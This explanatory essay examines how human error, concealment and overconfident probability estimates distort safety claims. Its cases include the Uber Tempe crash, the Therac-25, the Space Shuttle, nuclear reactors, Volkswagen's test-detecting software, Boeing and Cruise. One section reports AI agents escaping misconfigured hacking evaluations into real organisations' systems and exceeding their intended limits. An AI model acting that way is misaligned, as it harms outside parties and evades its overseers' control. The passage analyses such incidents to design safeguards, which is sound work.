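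HEART can give very different miss rates for the same task. It multiplies the base error rate by at most 1.1 for prolonged, monotonous work, but by up to 17 for an important situation that a person seldom meets. A pharmacist who has just approved 900 correct doses fits both descriptions, so an assessor starting from a base rate of 0.02 could arrive at a miss rate of about 2% or 34%.

People also look less carefully when a machine has already given an answer, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. In a 1999 experiment by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, students watched gauges in a simulated cockpit. Students without a computer aid responded correctly to 97% of the events under study. Those with an aid that failed to announce the events responded correctly to only 59%, although their gauges showed all the information they needed.

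In "Automation Bias in Mammography" (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists mammograms with suggested ratings that supposedly came from an AI system, some of them deliberately wrong. Inexperienced readers rated about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced readers, the figures were 82% and 45%. The experiment included far more wrong suggestions than a good system would produce, so the readers had more reason to be suspicious than they would in a clinic.

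How closely people check a system also depends on how reliable they believe it is. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) had 240 people use a simulated AI system to check grammar, plan travel and answer questions about pictures. The system's accuracy differed between the tasks. On each item, participants either accepted its answer or acted on their own, and they stated how accurate they thought the system was.

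The participants adjusted these beliefs in the right direction, but only about half as far as Bayes' rule warranted. They also carried beliefs from one task to the next. Someone whose estimate was 10 percentage points higher at the end of one task began the next with an estimate 3 to 4 points higher. Whether they accepted an answer depended mainly on these beliefs. The study didn't test how well people catch rare errors, but it suggests how a supervisor might come to rely on a system where it is unreliable. A pharmacist who has seen the dosing program do well with adults may trust it too much with newborns and be slow to change her mind.

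### The crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A safety driver sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash in its 2019 report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*.

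The system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, which would have been early enough for the car to stop. It never classified her as a pedestrian, because its design did not allow for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. Its label for her switched between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object. Each time the label changed, the software discarded her earlier positions, so it could not determine that she was moving into the car's path.

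The system detected that a collision was imminent 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber's engineers had worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently, so they had programmed it to delay emergency braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the driver took over. After that second it was too late to avoid the crash. The design did not allow full braking merely to reduce the force of a collision, so the car sounded an alert and began to slow gently 0.2 seconds before impact. It hit Herzberg at 39 miles an hour.

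The safety driver repeatedly looked at her mobile phone during the trip. She looked down about six seconds before the crash and looked up about one second before it. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or at least hit her at a lower speed.

Uber's decisions determined how much depended on that driver's attention. About five months before the crash, it cut the number of people in each car from two to one. It filmed its drivers but seldom reviewed the recordings. It also switched off the Volvo's built-in emergency braking whenever Uber's system was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements, and its braking avoided the collision in 17 of them and cut the speed to below 10 miles an hour in the other three. Simulations by the brakes' maker are not ideal evidence, but these suggest that Uber gave up a valuable check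 that didn't depend on anybody paying attention.

The NTSB named the driver's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It found that Uber contributed by assessing risks poorly, overseeing its drivers weakly and failing to counter the complacency that automation encourages. The other contributing factors it listed were Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

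Multiplying the system's error rate by an ordinary driver's miss rate would have badly underestimated this risk. The driver missed Herzberg because she wasn't watching, not because Herzberg was especially hard to see, and drivers are more likely to stop watching when a car nearly always drives itself correctly. After the crash, Uber removed the one-second delay and left Volvo's braking switched on.

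### What "94% of crashes" means

Supporters of driverless cars have often said that human error causes 94% of crashes, which seems to imply that removing the driver would prevent nearly all of them. The figure comes from a short NHTSA summary by Santokh Singh (2015), *Critical Reasons for Crashes Investigated in the National Motor Vehicle Crash Causation Survey*. Investigators examined 5,470 American crashes from 2005 to 2007 and assigned each a "critical reason", usually the last failure before the crash. They assigned it to a driver in 94% of cases, a vehicle in about 2%, the surroundings in 2%, and unknown reasons in the rest.

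According to the summary, the critical reason is not meant to be read as the cause of the crash. If a driver brakes too late at a badly lit junction, the late braking is the critical reason, even though better lighting might have prevented the crash. Counting only the last failure will nearly always attribute the crash to whoever was in control at the end. That method would probably count the Tempe crash as a driver's error too, and it would omit the decisions to delay braking and remove the second person.

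The 94% figure also doesn't show what a driverless car would do in the driver's place. In 2020, IIHS researchers examined crashes from the same survey and estimated that a car would avoid about a third of them if its only advantages were seeing better than people and never being drunk, tired or ill. To prevent most of the rest, it would also have to put safety ahead of speed, for instance by slowing down in bad weather. Waymo's 82% reduction in injury crashes shows that a cautious system can do much better than a third, at least on the roads where it operates. But that reduction was measured for one company's cars, and nobody could have derived it from the 94% figure.

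Critics object that automation moves errors from drivers to other people. Designers decide which road users the software recognises, technicians configure and update it, and remote staff answer queries from the vehicles. The remote assistant in Michigan who wrongly told a Waymo car that a school bus had no active signals made an error that a driver might have made. *State of science evolving perspectives on human error*, a review of the field, argues for shifting attention from individual errors to failures of whole systems.

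Removing the driver shifts human error to designers and remote assistants, but this can still be worthwhile. A designer has months to consider a problem that a driver must solve in a second, and colleagues can check the designer's work. But a designer's mistake affects every car that uses the design. Total harm falls if the remaining errors are rare enough to offset this wider effect. Testing that requires crash counts with and without human drivers, including crashes that begin with an error by a designer or remote assistant.

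### Errors in setting up a test

People also make mistakes when they build tests meant to reveal a system's dangers. To measure how well an AI agent can hack, testers give it simulated computers to attack. They often reduce its usual safeguards, because they would learn little about its abilities if it refused to attack. The main protection for everyone else is then the test's isolation from real networks.

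That isolation failed several times in 2026. In July, Anadolu Agency's "Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests" reported that three of Anthropic's models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations, the earliest in April.

HEART gives a rough idea of how easily this can happen. Preparing a test environment resembles one of its task types, setting up a system by following a procedure with some checking, which has a base error rate of 0.003. If a company prepares 1,000 environments and each has that chance of a serious mistake, the chance that at least one contains such a mistake is about 95%. The real rate could easily be ten times higher or lower, and most mistakes wouldn't open a route to the internet. But if one does, every run in that environment has the same opening, and an agent that tries many routes is likely to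 find it.

A mistake in the setup doesn't fully explain what an agent then does. Pan and colleagues find four separate failures in incidents of this kind: the agent found a way out, it continued past the intended limits, it affected real systems without authorisation, and the people running the evaluation oversaw it poorly. Correcting the network settings addresses the first failure, but the agent may still continue past its limits if it finds another way out.

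Pan and colleagues recommend specifying an agent's work as carefully as a junior employee's, while restricting its access as if nobody trusted it. They want the restrictions enforced by permissions and separate controls that the agent can't switch off. In a hacking test, for example, a different team could block outgoing connections and test the block before the agent starts. Two teams can still make the same mistake, but a working block doesn't depend on anyone noticing the agent's escape in time.

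## Errors in the risk calculation itself

When a failure is too rare for engineers to measure how often it happens, they calculate its probability. They list the ways it could happen, estimate the chance of each component failure or human error, and combine the estimates. If they leave out a cause, the result can be wrong even if the arithmetic is correct.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

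Suppose an analysis puts the probability of a disaster at one in a billion. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, point out in *Probing the Improbable* that this is the probability only if the analysis is sound. If X means that the disaster happens and A means that the argument is sound, then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

In their example, the analysis has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being seriously flawed, and if it is, the disaster has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening. The second term is then 10⁻³ × 10⁻³, or one in a million. The first term adds only about one in a billion, so the total is about a thousand times the published figure. If the disaster did happen, there would be a 99.9% chance that the analysis had been flawed.

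Lowering the published figure from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻¹² would barely change the total, which would still be about one in a million. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that a physicist spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ when discussing whether the Large Hadron Collider could create a dangerous black hole. At that level, practically all of the risk comes from the chance that the reasoning is wrong. Correcting for that chance would make a negligible difference to a claimed risk of 10%.

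The total depends heavily on two guesses. The table shows how many times higher than the claimed 10⁻⁹ the risk becomes.

| Chance that the analysis is flawed | If flawed, disaster has a 1 in 10 chance | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 11 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100,000 | 1,000 | 2 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 | 100 | 1.1 |

The formula is therefore a good reason to distrust a tiny number, but a poor way to replace it with a better one.

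### Where the guesses come from

Ord and colleagues base their flaw rate partly on retractions of scientific papers, most of which result from honest mistakes. About 6 in 100,000 biomedical papers are retracted, but a statistical model gives an estimated rate of between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal were scrutinized as closely as the leading ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted, so the true rate of serious flaws should be higher.

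They also use evidence from hospitals, where people have strong reasons to calculate correctly. Studies of drug charts imply dose errors in about 1% to 2% of cases. Risk analysts have more time and are probably better at arithmetic, so the authors consider one mistake per thousand simple calculations a reasonable guess. However, one check of papers in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* found errors in about 11% of statistical results.

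Most of those errors were slips in rounding or copying, which seldom affect a conclusion. If every slip counts as a flaw, the flaw rate is high, but the assumed chance of disaster given a flaw should be low. Combining the 11% figure with a disaster probability that fits only fundamental errors exaggerates the risk.

Correcting a flaw in a risk calculation can also leave the estimated risk very low. Physicists had calculated a chance below 2 × 10⁻⁹ a year that the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, an American accelerator, would produce a kind of matter that could consume the Earth. Their argument had about 30 steps. If each step had a 10⁻⁴ chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be 0.3%, more than a million times the calculated risk. The accelerator had been running for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a gap in the argument. It relied partly on the Earth having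 survived natural collisions, but people could only make that argument on a planet that had survived. After correcting for this, Tegmark and Bostrom still put the risk below 10⁻¹² a year.

If a risk is estimated at one in a billion, an error could mean that the true risk is far higher, but it could be only slightly lower. An estimate of 50% leaves equal room in both directions. Another objection is that any argument might be flawed, so no activity could ever be shown to be safe enough. Ord and colleagues reply that a second, independent argument reduces the problem. The safety case for the Large Hadron Collider used three arguments. The first was that any black holes it produced should evaporate. The second was that if they didn't, they should keep their electric charge, and natural ones would then have done visible damage. The third was that even if both of these arguments failed, any black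 hole able to consume the Earth quickly would already have destroyed dense stars. Three arguments are better than one, but they aren't fully independent if they rely on some of the same physics.

For the hospital's dosing program, suppose there is a 1% chance that the maker overlooked something like weights in pounds, and that the program would then fail once in a thousand doses. The average failure rate becomes 1.1 × 10⁻⁵, or about eight failures a year. But the hospital would most likely see none or one in a year, with a 1% chance of seeing about two a day. Staff who checked doses would soon notice failures that frequent. The formula matters most when people can't wait for such evidence, or when they trust the calculation so much that they dismiss the evidence.

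### The Therac-25

Between June 1985 and January 1987, a computer-controlled radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave six patients massive overdoses, some of them fatal. Leveson and Turner (1993) reconstruct the accidents in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*. The manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), had analysed the machine's safety in 1983 using a fault tree, a diagram that traces a hazard back to its possible causes and combines their probabilities. AECL assigned a probability of 10⁻¹¹ to "Computer selects wrong energy" and 4 × 10⁻⁹ to "Computer selects wrong mode", without justifying either number.

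The analysis counted only computer errors caused by faulty hardware or random disturbances, such as alpha particles. It assumed that testing had reduced programming errors, and it left out any that remained, so its tiny probabilities excluded systematic faults.

In March 1986, an operator in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-ray when she wanted "e" for electrons, and quickly corrected it. The machine needed about eight seconds to set its magnets, and the software could miss a correction made during that time. The patient should have received 180 rads. Later simulations suggested he received between 16,500 and 25,000 in less than a second, and he died five months later. In April the same thing happened to another patient, who died within three weeks.

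Fritz Hager, the hospital's physicist, worked with the operator until he could produce the malfunction at will by typing fast. AECL's engineers could not reproduce it until he explained this. For a practised operator correcting a common typing mistake, the probability of failure was far higher than one in a billion. It would also have risen as operators got faster, with no change to the machine.

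Analysts trusted the software partly because much of it had run for years on earlier machines without detectable errors, according to Computing Cases' *System Safety*. One of those machines, the Therac-20, had the same fault, but separate hardware circuits stopped the beam. At the University of Chicago, new students who edited their entries in unusual ways blew the machine's fuses, sometimes three times a week. The earlier safety record depended on both the software and the circuits, and AECL left many of the circuits out of the Therac-25.

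Another number made the accidents harder to recognise. After an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, in July 1985, AECL blamed a switch, although it couldn't reproduce the problem. It then told hospitals that its modifications had improved the hazard rate by at least five orders of magnitude. When a patient in Yakima, Washington, developed a striped burn that December, the staff considered chemotherapy and her heating pad as possible causes. The hospital's physicist later wrote that they had not believed the machine could have malfunctioned, given such an improvement.

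AECL's later analysis assigned every software event a rate of 10⁻⁴ per hour. *Safety analysis of the Therac-25* compares this to giving every possible failure of a car the same rate. The new figure was crude, but it at least allowed for software failure. The analysis led to ten hardware changes, including interlocks that worked independently of the computer.

In *The Therac-25* (2017), Leveson writes that every software accident she has studied followed a risk assessment that had been used to show it couldn't happen. Someone who studies accidents rarely sees the assessments that turned out right, so this doesn't show how often assessments fail. But she also describes the US Navy's SUBSAFE program, which does without such assessments because it accepts only evidence that people can verify, and this excludes predicted probabilities. Before SUBSAFE, the Navy had been losing a submarine about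 every three years, but it lost no SUBSAFE submarine in the program's first 54 years.

### The Space Shuttle

The physicist Richard Feynman served on the commission that investigated the loss of the Space Shuttle *Challenger* in January 1986. In his appendix to its report, *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, he found that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. Working engineers gave the higher estimates and managers the lower ones. He noted that at 1 in 100,000, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

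NASA eventually flew 135 missions and lost two shuttles, *Challenger* and, in 2003, *Columbia*. That is a loss rate of 1 in 68 flights, with a 95% interval from roughly 1 in 20 to 1 in 550. If the risk had been 1 in 100 on every flight, the chance of at least two losses would have been 39%. At 1 in 100,000, that chance would have been less than one in a million.

The shuttle's flight record is not enough to settle every disagreement Feynman found. For the main engines alone, the manufacturer's engineers estimated a failure chance of 1 in 10,000 per mission, NASA's engineers 1 in 300, and its managers 1 in 100,000. An independent consultant thought it was 1 or 2 in 100. The engines never caused the loss of a shuttle, but even if the chance had been 1 in 100 per mission, there would have been a 26% chance of no such loss across all the shuttle's missions.

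Managers were optimistic partly because known problems had not yet caused a disaster. Hot gas had eroded the rubber O-rings that sealed the joints of the booster rockets. On one flight the erosion reached a third of the depth at which a ring would fail, and officials called this "a safety factor of three". Feynman compared it to a new bridge in which a beam cracks a third of the way through under its normal load. The bridge hasn't collapsed, but the crack shows that its designers misunderstood something. The O-rings weren't supposed to erode at all, and nobody understood why the damage varied from flight to flight.

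The Federal Aviation Administration counted a crack in an engine's turbine blade as a failure, but NASA came to count only a blade that had broken completely. Under that definition, no engine had failed. Officials also cited one long run without cracks to defend their time limit for the blades, although two other long runs had produced 17 cracked blades between them.

The 24 successful flights before *Challenger* were weak evidence of safety. By the zero-failure rule, they supported only the claim that the risk per flight was at most about 12%. In *Shuttle Risk Progression*, NASA analyst Hamlin (2011) used three decades of experience to recalculate the risk of earlier flights. The recalculated risk barely improved over the first 25 flights and fell substantially only after the accidents had revealed its main causes. According to Orr (2015), it was 1 in 12 for the first flight and 1 in 90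 near the end of the program. The early figure may be too high, since a constant risk of 1 in 12 would have given only a 12% chance of completing 24 flights without a failure.

This recalculation helps separate errors caused by ignorance from those caused by wishful thinking. *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2014) estimates that the actual risk before *Challenger*'s last flight was about five times what a detailed analysis at the time would have shown. If the actual risk was still near 1 in 12, such an analysis would have given about 1 in 60. Unknown dangers can explain that factor of five, but not the factor of several thousand between the actual risk and the managers' figure.

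*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) notes that the *Challenger* engineers had no large statistical trials, and argues that people often have to decide using rough expert judgments. The engineers' rough estimate of a 1 in 100 chance of failure was far closer to the shuttle's actual record than the figure that implied near-certain success.

### Nuclear reactors

The Reactor Safety Study of 1975, the first detailed risk assessment of its kind, predicted about one core melt per 20,000 years of reactor operation in the United States. By 2014 the world's reactors had run for about 15,000 years in total, which at the predicted rate implies 0.75 core melts. The size of the prediction's error depends on which events analysts count.

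| What counts as an event | Events | Reactor-years per event | Frequency compared with the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accidents with a core melt (Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, Fukushima) | 3 | 5,000 | 4 times |
| The same, with Fukushima's three reactors counted separately | 5 | 3,000 | 7 times |
| Core damage under a wider definition | 8 | 1,900 | 11 times |

It makes sense to count Fukushima as one accident when estimating how often sites have disasters, and as three when estimating how often reactors melt down. But one tsunami disabled all three reactors, so the meltdowns weren't independent. Counting them separately in the usual statistical tests, which assume independence, exaggerates the evidence against the prediction.

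If the prediction were right, three accidents would happen by chance about 4% of the time. Some analysts use a higher estimate of one accident per 10,000 reactor-years, as *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012) does. At that rate, three or more accidents would happen 19% of the time, so three accidents are only weak evidence against the estimate. The American study also didn't cover Chernobyl's reactor, which was a Soviet design.

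Benjamin and colleagues defend the original study on different grounds, arguing that only Fukushima came from a kind of risk that analysts knew about, and that one such accident in 15,000 reactor-years is close to the prediction. The other two accidents involved poor instruments and operator actions that the risk models had left out. This is a reasonable defence of the calculation the analysts did, but people near a reactor face the risk from all causes. The second term in Ord and colleagues' formula covers the risk from causes the analysts omitted.

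Researchers also disagree about whether the nuclear industry has learned from its accidents. Rose and Sweeting estimated one core melt per 3,704 reactor-years and found little or no learning. They had to use lists compiled by a newspaper and an academic because the International Atomic Energy Agency had no public list. Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2015), in *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings*, studied 174 accidents, most of them much smaller, and found that the rate of accidents costing at least $20 million fell markedly after Chernobyl. Both findings could be right, since a handful of core melts is too few to reveal a trend. Fukushima accounted for about 60% of the total cost of all 174 accidents, so a falling accident rate offers limited reassurance about the worst accidents.

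### Why the figures for airliners hold up

Airliners are the best counterexample to this pessimism. Regulators require that any system failure that could destroy an airliner be expected at most about once in a billion flight hours, a rate that testing can't establish. Yet airliners are about as safe as the figures imply. The International Air Transport Association counted seven fatal accidents in 40.6 million flights in 2024. If flights average a little over two hours, that is about one fatal accident per 13 million flight hours, from all causes.

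The requirement is based on past accident rates. The European certification guidance AMC 25.1309 explains that airliners once had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and that aircraft systems caused about a tenth of them. This gave a limit of 10⁻⁷ per hour for all systems together. Regulators assumed that systems could cause a disaster in about a hundred ways, so they limited each one to 10⁻⁹ per hour. The accident record supports the total, but seven accidents a year are too few to confirm a hundred separate estimates.

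The sociologist John Downer explains the success in "The Aviation Paradox" (2017). He argues that the calculations made before a new airliner enters service could not by themselves establish its reliability. They turn out right because manufacturers change their designs slowly, so each new model resembles aircraft that have flown for many millions of hours. Investigators examine accidents in detail, and manufacturers correct the problems identified, both in the existing fleet and in later designs. There are far fewer reactors, and they have had too few accidents to learn from in this way.

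Rockets offer some independent support. Benjamin and colleagues estimate that the early Soviet Molniya and Soyuz rockets, developed in a hurry, were about ten times as likely to fail as their known risks implied. The American Delta's early failure rate was close to what its known risks implied. Its designers had based it on an older rocket, the Thor, and replaced parts that had proved unreliable.

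Most of the Boeing 737 MAX's design had been in service for decades, but Boeing added new software that could push the nose down in response to a single sensor. Its safety analysis assumed that pilots would recognise a malfunction and counter it within seconds, which earlier service had not tested. Two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people in roughly the first half a million flights. Earlier 737s had about 0.2 fatal accidents per million flights. At that rate, the chance of two or more fatal accidents in half a million flights would have been about 0.5%.

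### Whether AI systems meet the same conditions

Driverless taxis have begun to build up the long service that Downer describes. At an average of 25 miles an hour, Waymo's 271 million miles amount to about 11 million hours. The world's airliners fly that many hours in roughly six weeks. AI agents may perform enormous numbers of tasks, but those tasks add little to the evidence if users don't record the failures or if the tasks keep changing.

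Gradual design changes are harder to detect. Waymo's school-bus fault appeared with a routine software release, and companies that build agents on another firm's language model may not control when that model changes. An airliner's maker can usually show which functions a software update leaves unchanged, but this is much harder after retraining a neural network.

Accident investigation works fairly well for driverless cars. The NTSB reconstructed the Tempe crash to within a tenth of a second, and American companies have to report crashes and file recalls. It is less certain that the findings will prevent a recurrence. Waymo's cars entered closed freeway lanes again after the June repair, and a developer can't inspect a retrained network for the old fault the way a mechanic can inspect a replaced part. Investigations of agents also depend heavily on what the developer and its customers logged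 and agree to share.

Nothing about AI prevents developers from slowing down. The maker of the dosing program could freeze a version for several years, and 500 hospitals could pool their failure reports and have outside experts investigate every wrong dose. At 2,000 doses a day each, those hospitals would give three million doses in three days, enough to support the claim of one failure in a million if none went wrong. But patients would wait longer for improvements, and pharmacists would have to work around any fault the maker had found but not yet repaired.

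## Deception by designers and operators

Pooled reports from 500 hospitals are useful only if the hospitals and the maker report the failures they see. If someone hides the failures, a dangerous program can have a clean record, and a longer clean record may be no more informative than a shorter one.

### How much a clean report can prove

Suppose the dosing program is either safe (S) or unsafe (U), and the maker sends the hospital a report (R) of many doses without a failure. Bayes' rule gives the new odds that the program is safe:

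P(S | R) / P(U | R) = P(S) / P(U) × P(R | S) / P(R | U)

The last fraction is the factor by which the report multiplies the odds of safety. Its numerator can't exceed 1. Let q be the probability that someone would hide an unsafe program's failures and produce a clean report. The denominator is then at least q, so the factor is at most 1/q. If q is 0.05, the report can multiply the odds by at most 20.

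Longer tests don't raise this limit, because they only make it less likely that an unsafe program passed by luck. If t is the chance that it would pass an honest test, then

P(R | U) = q + (1 − q)t

As the test gets longer, t shrinks towards zero but q stays the same. In the table, a safe program is assumed never to fail and an unsafe one to fail once in a thousand doses.

| Failure-free doses reported | Factor if the maker is certainly honest | Factor if q = 0.05 |
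|---|---|---|
| 2,995 | 20 | 10.3 |
| 5,990 | 400 | 19.1 |
| 29,950 | about 10 trillion | 20 |

A hospital that starts out 50% sure that the program is safe can therefore become at most about 95% sure. If it starts at 10%, it can't get past 69%. Further clean reports from the same maker don't help if a maker who hid failures once would keep hiding them.

Estimating q is hard because successful concealment leaves no public record. The share of all makers caught lying is a poor estimate, since q applies only to makers of unsafe programs, who have the most to hide.

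The limit applies whether or not anyone intends to deceive. A manager who sincerely blames every failure on a nurse's mistake files the same clean report as one who lies. The threat of prosecution might deter the liar, but the sincere manager doesn't believe there is anything to confess.

*Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) shows that more favourable evidence can reduce confidence. In its example, a witness at an unbiased police line-up picks out a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one 13% of the time. One line-up in a hundred is biased, and there 90% of witnesses pick the suspect regardless of guilt. If the suspect is as likely to be guilty as innocent beforehand, the probability of guilt peaks at about 94% with three unanimous witnesses. It then falls as more witnesses agree, because a long unanimous run suggests a biased line-up. Similarly,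 the hospital should be suspicious of a log that shows a million doses with no errors, not even a late dose.

### What an independent source adds

Suppose other hospitals keep their own dosing logs, and those logs would also have a 5% chance of being clean if the program were unsafe. If the two chances are independent, the combined evidence can multiply the odds that the program is safe by at most 1/(0.05 × 0.05), or 400. A hospital starting with even odds could then be up to 99.75% sure that the program is safe. Even a second source with a 20% chance of missing or hiding the failures would raise the limit from 20 to 100, which no amount of extra testing by the maker could do.

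The gain is smaller if the sources are connected. If the second source would also look clean half the time when the maker is hiding failures, the limit is 40. If the second source is an auditor who reads only logs the maker has edited, the limit stays at 20.

### Volkswagen's emissions software

Volkswagen sold about 590,000 diesel cars in the United States with software that recognised the official emissions test. Regulators ran the test on rollers, using published patterns of speed. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*, the software kept nitrogen oxide emissions within the legal limit when it detected one of these patterns. On the road it cut back the emissions controls, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the limit.

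Volkswagen hid its test-recognising software from regulators and customers for years. In a statement of facts published by the U.S. Department of Justice, the company admitted that its engineers had raised objections in 2006. A supervisor decided to go ahead and told them, in effect, not to get caught. In 2012 engineers suspected that some cars were staying in test mode on the road and damaging their exhaust systems. Two supervisors told the engineers to destroy the document they had used to explain the software. The engineers then made the software better at recognising a test by having it check whether anyone was turning the steering wheel. Volkswagen installed this change in existing cars and told their owners that the update would improve the cars.

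The cars would pass the official test however much they polluted on the road, so q was 1 and passing, even thousands of times, was no evidence of clean driving. Researchers at West Virginia University measured emissions from three diesel cars on the road, and two, both Volkswagens, exceeded the limit by up to about 40 times. According to prosecutors, Volkswagen gave regulators false technical explanations for over 18 months after the university published the results in March 2014. In September 2015, the company admitted using the software, the Los Angeles Times (2017) reports.

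Volkswagen pleaded guilty to three felonies in 2017 and agreed to pay $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties, on top of earlier settlements worth more than $15 billion. It also had to test its cars on the road with the same kind of portable equipment that had exposed it. DW reported that a German court convicted four former managers of fraud in May 2025 and sentenced two of them to prison. The sentences were not yet final, according to Mexico Business News' *Ex-Volkswagen Execs Sentenced for Dieselgate Fraud in Germany*, and the case against the former chief executive, Martin Winterkorn, remained suspended because of his health.

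### Boeing and the 737 MAX

In a January 2021 agreement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had misled the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) group that decides what training pilots need. The deception concerned a change to the software that could push the 737 MAX's nose down. Boeing had first described the software as working only in an unusual high-speed manoeuvre, but later extended it to low speeds, such as those after takeoff. The two pilots learned of this in 2016 but didn't tell the group, which left the software out of its 2017 training report.

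Boeing wanted pilots of older 737s to be able to fly the MAX without expensive simulator training, and full disclosure could have jeopardised that. Other Boeing employees did tell the FAA staff who assessed the aircraft's design about the change, but the FAA group that needed the information learned of it only after the first crash, in October 2018.

The 2021 agreement postponed prosecution on a charge of conspiracy to defraud the United States, and Boeing agreed to pay over $2.5 billion, mostly in compensation to airlines. In 2022 a jury acquitted Mark Forkner, one of the two pilots, of fraud. In 2024 prosecutors said Boeing had breached the agreement. The company agreed to plead guilty, but Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the terms.

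The Justice Department then changed course and asked O'Connor in May 2025 to dismiss the case. Under the new deal, Boeing agreed to pay or invest about $1.1 billion, including $444.5 million for the victims' families, a $243.6 million fine and more than $455 million for its own safety and compliance programs, according to The Standard's *US judge approves Trump administrations decision to drop Boeing criminal case*. O'Connor dismissed the case on 6 November 2025. He agreed with the families that the deal "fails to secure the necessary accountability", but wrote that he had no authority to refuse, FlightGlobal reports. No court convicted Boeing, so the evidence of deception is the company's own admission. The jury that acquitted Forkner was not convinced of his individual guilt.

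### Cruise's crash report

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi ran over her and stopped. Its sensors did not detect her underneath, so it tried to pull over and dragged her more than 20 feet.

The next morning, Cruise employees described the crash to NHTSA in a video call without mentioning the dragging. They tried to show a video of the crash, but technical problems kept the part with the dragging from playing. Cruise's written report that afternoon also omitted the dragging, although NHTSA required a description of what happened after the crash. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, Cruise gave the regulator a copy of the full video the same day, but did not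 correct the report then or in a later one.

Omitting the dragging did not change the number of crashes, but it hid a failure that could recur whenever a person was trapped under one of Cruise's cars. That failure was separate from the first impact, which followed another driver's collision and might have been unavoidable.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. The department said Cruise hadn't shown it footage of the dragging at their first meeting, but Cruise disputed this. A law firm hired by Cruise blamed poor leadership, misjudgments and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators. In November 2024 Cruise admitted it had filed a false report with intent to influence the investigation. It paid a $500,000 criminal fine, and prosecutors agreed to drop the charge if it met their conditions for three years. General Motors stopped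 funding the taxi business the following month.

The employees had tried to play the full video and then handed it over, so they were not trying to keep every record from NHTSA. But Cruise admitted the intent behind the written report, so the report was more than a clerical mistake.

### Drivers and staff who hide failures

People who use a system can also make its record look better than it is. Some cars that steer themselves under a driver's supervision check whether the driver is paying attention by sensing force on the steering wheel. The Autopilot Buddy, a weight that attaches to a Tesla's wheel, stops the car's reminders to hold the wheel, so the driver can look away while the car's log shows hands on the wheel. In 2018 NHTSA told the seller to take it off the market. A company that relied on such logs would overestimate how closely drivers supervise its cars. A camera pointed at the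 driver's eyes is harder to fool, but it works only if the company acts on what it records.

Staff also leave incidents out of logs, often without meaning to deceive anyone. In *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012), the inspector general of the US health department compared harm found in patients' medical records with American hospitals' incident reports. Staff had reported only 14% of these harmful events. They had not recognised 61% as reportable, and had failed to report the other 25% even though they usually reported events of that kind.

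If staff log a random 14% of a dosing program's failures, a test of the usual length provides very little evidence that the program is safe. For a program at the limit of the zero-failure rule, the log would contain an average of 0.42 failures instead of three, and it would be clean 66% of the time instead of 5%. A clean log would multiply the odds of safety by at most 1.5, not 20. Testing seven times as many doses would restore the factor to 20, because staff would have more failures to record. Extra doses wouldn't reveal failures that staff never consider reportable, such as late doses on a ward where nobody counts lateness as an incident.

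### Choosing which benchmark scores to publish

AI developers can mislead people with accurate scores by choosing which ones to publish. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. It found that some companies privately tested several versions of a model and published only the score of the version they chose. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4.

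The more test attempts a company hides, the weaker a published pass is as evidence that its model is good. Suppose a bad model has a 5% chance of passing. If the company tests 27 bad versions independently and reports only the best result, the chance of at least one pass is 1 − 0.95²⁷, or 75%. The published pass then multiplies the odds that the model is good by at most 1.3, compared with at most 20 if the company had run only one test.

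The size of the effect on Chatbot Arena is disputed. In one place the study reports a simulated gain of about 100 points from testing ten versions, and in another about 50 points from testing twenty. Arena, which runs the site, replied that the simulation used an arbitrary spread of scores. Arena estimates that the gain is about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and that it disappears as new users vote.

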